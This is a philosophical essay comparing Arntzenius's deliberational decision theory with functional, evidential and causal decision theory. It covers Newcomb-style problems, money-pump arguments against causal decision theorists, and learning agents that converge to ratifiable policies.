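Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Arntzenius for the claim that followers of EDT can expect to suffer from learning more. This is accurate. In his example, Mary bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and she is convinced that the Yankees will win 90% of them. For each game she must choose between a bet on the Yankees, which pays $1 if they win and loses $2 if they don't, and a bet on the Red Sox, which pays $2 if they win and loses $1 if they don't. With no further information,

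EU(Yankees) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.70

EU(Red Sox) = 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.70

so she bets on the Yankees. Now suppose that before each bet, a perfect predictor truthfully tells her whether she will win it. If she hears that she will win, the Yankees bet is worth 1 to her and the Red Sox bet is worth 2. If she hears that she will lose, they are worth −2 and −1. As a follower of EDT, she bets on the Red Sox either way. The Yankees still win 90% of the games, so she now loses an average of $0.70 a game instead of gaining $0.70. She would have done better to ignore the announcements.

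According to Arntzenius, a CDT agent would keep betting on the Yankees. An FDT agent presumably would too, since she acts as she would have committed herself to act. But in a footnote, Arntzenius assumes that his causal decision theorist has no credences about which bet he will make. Otherwise, hearing whether he will win or lose would tell him something about the game.

The assumption is awkward because the theory Arntzenius proposes two sections later is about such credences. Let q be a deliberator's credence that she will bet on the Yankees, with her credences conditional on each bet held fixed. If she hears that she will lose, the Yankees bet is worth 1 − 3q and the Red Sox bet is worth 3q − 1, so she is in equilibrium only at q = 1/3. If she hears that she will win, being certain of either bet is an equilibrium. Certainty of betting on the Red Sox has the higher utility, 2 rather than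 1, so Arntzenius's rider selects it. So after hearing that she will win, his ideally rational person expects to do what Mary does. The example shows that information can hurt followers of EDT, but not that followers of deliberational decision theory would do better.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, raise two objections on behalf of EDT. They argue first that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's work on belief in backward causation, and second that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of bets. Even if the second objection is right, Mary still makes less money with the announcements than without them, which is all that Yudkowsky and Soares need for their argument.

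### Randomizing in Damascus

The other two citations concern Death in Damascus. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. The ratio is the same as in the version with a $1 fare, so the equilibrium is also the same, with a credence of 50.05% in staying and 49.95% in fleeing.

The functional decision theory paper describes four ways Carl might stop changing his mind. He could deceive himself about where he is going, recalculate until Death arrives, give up after some number of rounds, or use a pseudorandom coin to reach a "ratified" belief state (an equilibrium). The paper attributes the last of these to Arntzenius.

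Arntzenius's theory includes the belief state but not the coin, because he rejects interpreting mixed decisions as plans to randomize. The description does not quite fit Joyce either. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that Joyce's agent chooses each act with a probability equal to his credence that he will perform it, but Joyce permits any way of breaking the tie.

They next offer Carl a truly random coin for $1, which would give him an even chance of escaping Death. They claim that CDT with pseudorandomization "à la Arntzenius (2008) or Joyce (2012) performs no better", and omit the technical details. In Joyce's model, they say, Carl values a toss of his own pseudorandom coin at $500,500, exactly what he would expect from the random one, so he will not pay $1 for it. The figure is correct if one counts the $1,000 as money that Carl keeps by staying:

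CU(stay) = 0.4995 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 500,500

CU(flee) = 0.5005 × 1,000,000 = 500,500

A fair random coin is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 1,000, which is also 500,500, and subtracting its price leaves 500,499.

Arntzenius's agent has no pseudorandom coin to value, but in equilibrium he still gives no credence to buying the random one, for the same reason as in Ahmed's case. Yudkowsky and Soares object that Carl is certain he will die but ignores that certainty when he values each city, and this objection also applies to Arntzenius's agent. They add that one could use this mismatch to turn CDT into a money pump, but they do not construct one. Their other complaint, that Carl wastes $1,000 about half the time, again applies to Arntzenius's agent only if his credences are well calibrated.

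### Doing without ratification

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Fiona does not need to check whether her choice is ratifiable. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a small box contains $1,000, a large box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Fiona is almost certain that she will take only the large box, and therefore about 99% sure that it is full. She still doesn't switch to taking both, because when she imagines her algorithm outputting "both", she imagines that the predictor foresaw it. She expects $990,000 from taking only the large box and $11,000 from taking both, however confident she is that she will do either.

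The claim is convincing when whatever correlates with Fiona's choice also depends on her algorithm. It is less convincing when her choice would only be evidence of a fixed condition, such as the lesion in Murder Lesion. FDT, like CDT, holds the lesion fixed when comparing acts. If Fiona took her growing confidence that she would shoot as a sign that she had the lesion, shooting would look worse to her, and she would need an equilibrium as Carl does. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply, as they do about a similar case involving smoking, that a correlation among people in general may not hold among agents who all follow the same theory. But this does not follow from the definition of FDT, so they would have to show it for each case.

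### Leaving money in plain view

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Fiona sees two full boxes and takes only the large one. She reasons that if her algorithm's output on seeing full boxes were "both", the large box would probably be empty. If she takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty, the policy of leaving the $1,000 when both are full is worth $990,010 on average, and the policy of taking it is worth $11,000.

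Arntzenius had discussed the same case, with $10 and $1 in the boxes, and reached the opposite conclusion. He describes people who leave the dollar behind as insane. Everyone can foresee that they will end up richer than followers of CDT or EDT, but he thinks this hardly shows that they are more rational. Yudkowsky and Soares do not mention this passage, although it directly follows the baseball example in the same short section.

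The section replies to the objection that causal decision theorists can't be rational if they foreseeably end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. Arntzenius answers with two cases in which followers of EDT foreseeably end up poorer than someone else. This is a good reply to followers of EDT, because they agree that one should take both transparent boxes. It doesn't work against Fiona, who gets the larger sum from the transparent boxes and presumably wins money on the baseball too, and Arntzenius offers nothing else against her except the word "insane".

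Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the $1,000. First, followers of CDT and EDT would both commit themselves to leaving it if they had enough warning, so it should be rational to act as if one had already done so. Second, a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the large box, and a rational agent should not have to avoid information. Third, people who leave the $1,000 almost always find the large box full. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first two arguments are persuasive because of the third, which is the kind Arntzenius dismissed.

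Yudkowsky and Soares also have a good answer to the charge of insanity. In a case from Derek Parfit, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 once they arrive. Many people think she should pay, although by then she is safe. The case has the same structure as the transparent boxes, since in both she receives something worth $1,000,000 because someone predicted that she would later give up $1,000. A person who would pay the driver but take both boxes has to explain the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares recognise that the explanation may be moral, because she owes the driver her life. A causal decision theorist could then say that paying is decent but does not serve her own interests.

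### Who faces the same choice

Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, Schwarz connects Arntzenius's two cases with FDT, in *Why ain'cha rich?*. He argues that comparing people's winnings is informative only if they faced the same choice. If a host offers followers of CDT a five-star menu and followers of EDT only rotten meat or stale bread, the quality of their dinners is no evidence about who chose well.

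Yudkowsky and Soares would call the dinner unfair because the host rewards people for their theory. They consider Newcomb's predictor fair because she responds only to what she expects people to choose, however they arrive at that choice. But the person who sees $1,000,000 and the person who sees an empty box have different options, and there are several ways to decide whether they face the same choice. The table shows which choice does better under each of these ways.

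| People face the same choice if they share | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Baseball with announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general type of problem (FDT) | One box | One box | Yankees |
| Their information when choosing (Ahmed) | One box | Both boxes | Red Sox |
| The relevant facts outside their control (Schwarz) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Yankees |

The rows match the recommendations of FDT, EDT and CDT, so choosing a way of counting already means choosing a theory. Schwarz admits that he has no neutral justification for his own way of counting, and concludes that arguments from wealth always beg the question. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, also thinks such arguments show little, because for almost any two theories there are cases in which one does better on average than the other. So Arntzenius was right to reject wealth as the test, but this does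 not show that Fiona is insane.

### Schwarz's case against FDT

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, the editors rejected it, and he later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Like Arntzenius, he calls the verdict on the transparent boxes insane. He says the same of FDT's verdict on blackmail. A man could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, but FDT can imply that he should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz objects that this man is already being blackmailed, so he can no longer avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

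A reader commented on the post that FDT would tell the man to pay if the blackmailer were fallible enough. The error rate required can be calculated from Yudkowsky and Soares's own blackmail case, where the demand is $1,000 and the threatened loss is $1,000,000. If the blackmailer mistakenly targets a fraction e of those who would refuse, refusing costs $1,000,000e on average, so Fiona refuses only when e is below 0.1%. (They give 0.011% as an error rate at which she would pay, but must have meant 0.11%.) For a demand of $1 against the same loss, the threshold is one in a million. Schwarz answered that FDT still forbids paying the $1 in a possible case where the blackmailer is highly reliable but not perfect. He is right, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence, but the blackmailer has to be far more reliable than Schwarz's description suggests.

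Another of Schwarz's cases relies on the fact that an agent following FDT considers what would happen if the *theory* recommended something different, not only if he chose differently. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children, which leaves him worse off than a follower of CDT would be in his place. Some commenters objected that a father who faced the same choice would have had no reason to have children, unless his own existence had depended on it in the same way. Schwarz replied that the man only needs *evidence* that his father faced the same choice. This seems enough to raise a problem for FDT, though a full answer would need the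 account of impossible suppositions that FDT lacks.

Schwarz doubts that such an account is available. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If Fiona reasoned that way about her algorithm, she could conclude that if she took both boxes, the large one would be empty, and also that it would be full. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though each conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. But those mathematicians don't know which one is false, whereas Fiona is almost certain what her algorithm will output and has to reason about what would happen if it output something else.

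Schwarz allows that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes in a world like ours if they followed FDT. But if he were designing a successful agent, he would give it CDT and change what it cares about. The agent would refuse blackmail if it were too proud to give in to threats, and it would cooperate with its twin if it cared about the twin. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise. Yudkowsky and Soares think they are common, and expect AI systems to face them often because programmers can copy programs and predict what they will do.

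## Demski, Oesterheld and others on ratifiability

Other researchers who expect AI systems to face predictors have asked whether a predictor could make money from an agent that follows CDT, and what such an agent would learn to do. The main contributors are Abram Demski, who has worked at MIRI, and the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld. They use much the same notion of equilibrium as Arntzenius, but nothing in their citations suggests that they got it from him. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, cite his article in one footnote, as a source of cases in which followers of EDT disagree with their earlier selves. Oesterheld's paper on learning agents does not cite him. Demski credits ratifiability to Richard Jeffrey and the idea of settling into it to Skyrms, and he draws on Joyce for mixed decisions. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and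 the Logic of Decision*, also credits Jeffrey with bringing this equilibrium concept into individual decision theory. None of these arguments is aimed at Arntzenius, so whether each applies to his theory has to be checked separately.

### The ticket that never pays

The simplest case is Yudkowsky's $1 ticket, which pays $11 if the buyer survives Death in Damascus. Suppose an agent starts out 99.99% sure that she will stay in Damascus and does not revise that credence while choosing. She thinks Aleppo is safe, so she flees there and buys the ticket. Once she notices that she is fleeing, she expects to die in Aleppo and will sell the ticket back for a cent.

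Equilibrium reasoning removes her confidence in Aleppo, but she still wants the ticket. Suppose travel is free, so that in equilibrium she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. She has four options, because she can go to either city with or without a ticket. Whichever city she has in mind, adding the ticket raises the causal utility by 0.5 × 11 − 1 = 4.50. No act without a ticket can have positive credence in equilibrium, so Arntzenius's ideally rational person ends deliberation certain that she will buy the ticket and that it will not pay out. She would pay up to $5.50 for it.

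She makes this mistake only because the ticket is bundled with the choice of city. If someone offered it separately, before or after that choice, she would refuse it, because she would value it by her credence in surviving, which is zero. Under CDT, she holds Death's location fixed only while she compares the acts now open to her. The more elaborate schemes for taking money from followers of CDT exploit the same difference between how an agent values an act while choosing it and how she values it at any other time.

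### Adversarial Offer

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main case, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both of them think her predictions are 75% accurate, so he can expect to lose $0.25 on whichever box he buys (0.25 × $3 − $1). But at least one box must contain money, so he has to assign at least one of them a probability of 0.5 or more of containing it. Under CDT, buying that box has an expected gain of at least $0.50 (0.5 × $3 − $1), so he buys a box instead of declining both.

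An agent in deliberational equilibrium does no better. Suppose that when the seller is wrong about which box the agent will buy, she has predicted the other one. If his credence is p that he will buy the first box and 1 − p that he will buy the second, the first is full with probability 0.25p + 0.75(1 − p). The boxes look equally good at p = 1/2, where each has a causal utility of 0.50. Declining is worth 0, so it gets no credence. He finishes deliberating certain that he will buy a box, even though his conditional credences imply an expected loss of 25 cents if he does.

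He would gain 50 cents on average if the tie-breaker were unpredictable, but then the seller would not be 75% accurate. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that she needs to predict only slightly better than chance if she adjusts the prize. At 55% accuracy, any prize between $2 and about $2.22 would attract the buyer and still make her a profit. People are often this predictable. One online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

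A defender of ratifiability might give the buyer a coin that the seller can't predict, so that buying each box with probability 1/2 is ratifiable and profitable. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller could leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will use the coin. They conclude that no option is ratifiable in this variant, because a buyer who knows he will toss the coin would rather buy nothing.

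Arntzenius's theory still has equilibria here if one treats tossing the coin as a further act, as he recommends. Suppose the seller predicts perfectly which of the four acts the buyer will choose. Let x be the buyer's credence in buying each box directly and n his credence in buying nothing; the rest of his credence is in tossing the coin. Each box is full with probability x + n, so buying either one, or tossing for them, is worth 3(x + n) − 1. If n is positive, this value has to be 0, so n can't exceed 1/3. In every equilibrium, the buyer is therefore at least two-thirds confident that he will buy a box, and any box he buys will be empty. Arntzenius's rider selects the highest-utility equilibrium, which has x = 1/2 and n = 0, so the buyer is certain to lose a dollar.

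### Paying to avoid one's own choice

A causal decision theorist can object that calling the original offer an "expected loss" begs the question, since the two sides disagree about which expectation matters. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a stage that guarantees a loss. On Monday, after the seller has made her prediction, the buyer can pay $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's offer. The seller does not try to predict whether he will pay, and he cannot commit on Monday to declining the boxes on Tuesday.

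On Monday the buyer treats Tuesday's purchase like any other event and expects to lose 25 cents on it. He therefore pays 20 cents to avoid it, although refusing both offers would have cost him nothing. Equilibrium reasoning doesn't change this, because his choice on Monday is not evidence about the boxes, and so deliberation makes him certain that he will pay. This result is harder for Arntzenius to disown than the wasteful journey to Aleppo, because it doesn't depend on how the buyer breaks a tie.

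A defender of CDT could call this ordinary inconsistency over time, which EDT also exhibits when someone sees the contents of transparent boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that in such cases something happens between the earlier and later perspectives. Either the agent learns what is in the boxes or, in the standard Newcomb problem, the predictor makes her prediction. Nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday. Arntzenius's theory therefore sets the buyer against a future self who knows nothing new, although he had complained that EDT sets a person against a better-informed future self.

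Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two repairs. In the first, the buyer follows on Tuesday the plan he would have committed to on Monday. He then refuses to pay for the cancellation, but would still buy a box if he faced Adversarial Offer alone. In the second, he uses several probability distributions at once and judges each option by its worst case. He then declines both boxes in Adversarial Offer but still takes both in Newcomb's problem. The second repair seems better, but it requires giving up the single set of credences that makes up Arntzenius's equilibrium.

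### Demski's contract

Demski gave a more general argument in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a forum post that he later replaced with a stricter version. The argument applies whenever the agent gives positive probability to an act whose causal utility differs from its expected value given that she performs it. A bookmaker sells her a contract on that act shortly before she decides, and offers to buy it back as part of the decision.

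The purchase of the first box in Adversarial Offer is such an act. In equilibrium it has probability 1/2, a causal utility of 0.50 and a conditional value of −0.25. Let the contract pay 0.50 minus whatever the buyer gains from the first box, and let it be void if he doesn't buy that box. If he buys it and it is empty, he has gained −1 and the contract pays him 1.50. If the box is full, he has gained 2 and owes 1.50. Before deciding, he values the contract at

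0.5 × (0.75 × 1.50 − 0.25 × 1.50) = 0.375

so he will gladly pay 20 cents for it. While deciding, he holds the contents of the boxes fixed and thinks the first is equally likely to be full or empty. The contract then seems worthless to him if he buys the first box, and it is void if he buys the second. Either way he accepts 10 cents for it, and he has lost 10 cents on a contract that he no longer holds.

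The scheme fails if he foresees the second offer, because he then expects to sell the contract back at a loss and has no reason to buy it. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognised this problem with a similar scheme, in which the seller lets the buyer return his box for a fee. To avoid the problem, they put the extra decision before the offer. Their version is therefore more damaging for an agent who knows all the rules.

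Demski's critics also asked why an agent who knows how she decides would give positive probability to more than one act. If she is certain of what she will do, the argument applies only to that act, for which the two values should agree. Someone certain of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is therefore safe from the contract. But Arntzenius cannot use this defence in unstable problems, where his theory requires intermediate credences.

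Demski concludes that a good account of what an act would bring about should agree with the agent's conditional expectations, at least for acts she might perform. He does not conclude that EDT is right, because he thinks it fails in other cases. In Death in Damascus, the causal theorist would have to stop treating Death's location as fixed while comparing cities. Demski had earlier proposed a rule with that result, on which an agent must treat an event as an effect of her act if learning of the event would change her probability for the act. He described the rule as rough, and it differs greatly from causation in the ordinary sense, since it treats Death's appointment, which was made yesterday, as an effect of the agent's choice.

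### When deliberation brings EDT and CDT together

Demski arrived at ratifiability while looking for a compromise between the two theories, and later recognised it as Jeffrey's condition. For problems in which no act meets the condition, he allowed mixed decisions. He suggested, with Joyce in mind, that to decide is really to form a state of belief about the act, and that the agent may then perform any act consistent with that state. This is close to Arntzenius's reading of mixed decisions, except that Demski would have the agent pick an act at random with the equilibrium probabilities.

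Demski then assumed the same self-knowledge for agents who follow EDT. If an agent already knows the probabilities with which she will act, she learns less from her act about anyone who predicted her from those probabilities. She takes both boxes if the predictor can't foresee the outcome of her randomizing. The theories still differ when the predictor knows more about her act than she does, as Death does.

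This is a version of an older defence of EDT. Ellery Eells argued that whatever lets the predictor foresee a rational person's choice must work through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows them, her act gives her no further evidence about the boxes. Philosophers call this knowledge a metatickle, by analogy with a bodily sensation that reveals a hidden cause.

Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* why Skyrms thought the defence failed. Suppose a follower of EDT raises her credence in whichever act looks better, and the evidential link between her act and what is in the boxes weakens as she becomes sure of either act. With $1,000,000 and $1,000 at stake, taking one box looks better as long as it makes the million more probable by over 0.001. Someone who starts out undecided therefore moves towards one box, which weakens the link. She stops when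 taking one box makes the million more probable by exactly 0.001, at an equilibrium where she still leans heavily towards one box, which is not the equilibrium that CDT recommends.

Huttegger changes one of this model's assumptions and describes plausible ways of deliberating that end in taking both boxes. He allows that conflict remains when a person expects not to be fully effective as an agent. His approach depends on letting credences conditional on acts change during deliberation, whereas Arntzenius thought it most natural to keep them fixed.

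That flexibility does not resolve decision instability. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) extends Huttegger's framework to unstable problems and shows that, on a plausible specification of the tickle, the framework gives no resolute answer. It also proves that, for a range of problems with two acts and two states, one can tell in advance whether the specification matters. So reconciling the two theories in Newcomb's problem would not remove the cases that led Arntzenius to equilibrium.

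### What learning agents converge to

An agent might also reach equilibrium by trial and error. A commenter on *When is CDT Dutch bookable* suggested that CDT agents who kept losing money might eventually split their bets about evenly, after which exploiting them would no longer be profitable. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, including Oesterheld, proved several theorems about when learning leads to an equilibrium.

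They study agents that estimate the long-run reward of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each situation, and in their environments the rewards can depend on the policy as well as on the action. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action to which it assigns a positive probability has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. This is Arntzenius's equilibrium condition with probabilities of acting in place of credences.

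Their central theorem is that if such an agent's policy converges, and its estimates become accurate for the policy it converges to, that policy is strongly ratifiable in every situation the agent visits infinitely often. This is because if the agent kept taking an inferior action, its estimates would eventually reflect this and it would stop taking that action.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p gets 10p on average when it takes one and 5 + 10p when it takes both. Taking both always looks better by 5, so the agent can converge only to taking both, which gives it a reward of 5 instead of the 10 it would get by always taking one box. The theorem therefore describes what these agents can converge to without giving any reason to think they should.

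Bell and colleagues also prove that a strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. Like Arntzenius, they use a fixed point theorem and need continuity. Arntzenius defended continuity by appealing to the laws of physics. Bell and colleagues instead note that anyone who estimates a policy by sampling from it will respond to it continuously.

The existence of a ratifiable policy does not guarantee that an agent will converge to it. In their version of Death in Damascus, Death can predict the probabilities the agent uses to randomize but not the outcome, so going to each city with probability 1/2 is both ratifiable and optimal, with an average reward of 5. An agent that almost always goes to whichever city currently looks better cannot learn this policy, because it never randomizes evenly. Death expects it in the city it currently favours,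 so it earns almost nothing there, switches to the other city and meets Death again. Even if it went to each city half the time over the long run, it would not get the benefit of randomizing evenly on each choice.

Agents that let the probability of each action rise smoothly with its estimated reward do better. In a version of the problem with a smaller penalty for meeting Death in Aleppo, they reliably learned the best policy, which is to go there two-thirds of the time, if they became decisive slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability. These agents drift away from that policy whenever they come close to it, and the researchers proved that the agents' policy almost surely never converges. Arntzenius avoids this difficulty by assuming that an ideally rational person starts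 in equilibrium, but no one can assume this of a system that has to learn.

Training may affect what a model says about decision theory as well as how it acts. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an initial experiment in which the language model Kimi K2.6 became more sympathetic to CDT, even in abstract discussion, after reinforcement learning in games against a twin. This fits the theory, because against an opponent who follows the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium, and the only equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect. But Bell and colleagues did not analyse methods that adjust a policy directly, which are common in training language models, so their theorem does not show that this change had to happen.

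### Several equilibria

The starting point of deliberation can decide the outcome in problems like Arntzenius's left and right boxes, where a perfect predictor fills only the box she expects you to choose. If the prizes are instead $10 in box A and $1 in box B, and p is your credence that you will choose A, then A is worth 10p and B is worth 1 − p. The two are equal when p = 1/11.

| Credence in A | Causal utility of A | Causal utility of B | Effect of further deliberation |
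|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | None |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Moves towards B |
| 1/11 | 0.91 | 0.91 | None |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | Moves towards A |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | None |

Someone who starts just below 1/11 therefore gets $1, and someone who starts just above it gets $10, even though Arntzenius's rider selects certainty of A for both.

A learning agent can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the predictor samples from the agent's policy, which chooses B 95% of the time and A 5% of the time. The agent will find that A pays 50 cents on average and B pays 95 cents. More trials at that rate will only make it more confident that B is better. A will look better than B only if the agent tries it more than one time in eleven.

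Demski raised a problem for any rule that selects the equilibrium with the highest expected value. To people who love smoking but would hate to discover this about themselves, an equilibrium that leaves them unsure looks better than one that reveals it, even though being in that equilibrium would not change whether they love smoking. He did not mention Arntzenius, but the objection applies to the rider, which also favors a set of credences because having them would be good news. Demski suggested choosing among equilibria by CDT instead, but conceded that this does not solve anything because it raises the question of which credences to use.

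The rider has a better justification if the predictor works by simulation. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that nearly perfect prediction is possible only if the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts. A participant then can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation, so her choice may cause the box to be filled. Neal concludes that CDT recommends taking one box against such a predictor and both boxes against a merely good one. The same reasoning would give someone facing the $10 and $1 boxes a causal reason to choose A. It does not support the rider in general, because her choice would have no such effect if the predictor relied on statistics.

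Starting beliefs also matter in more ambitious models of learning. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), agents treat themselves as part of the world they predict. Two identical such agents either always defect or converge to cooperation, depending on their prior. A prior that favours simple worlds makes cooperation more likely, because a world containing two copies of one agent takes roughly half as long to describe as a world containing two different agents. Arntzenius never offers a reason like this for starting with beliefs that lead to one outcome rather than another.

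Another approach evaluates whole policies instead of looking for equilibria. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent that considers a set of hypotheses and chooses the policy with the best guaranteed expected value. It finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem because Aryal and colleagues let the predictor's response vary with the policy under evaluation. Caution alone would not be enough, since the pessimistic version of CDT that Oesterheld and Conitzer describe would still take both boxes.

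An agent of that kind would also choose A in the $10 and $1 case, wherever it started. The rider also selects A in that case, but it compares only equilibria. In Bell and colleagues' Newcomb problem, taking both boxes is the only equilibrium, so the rider makes no difference and the agent gets 5 instead of 10.
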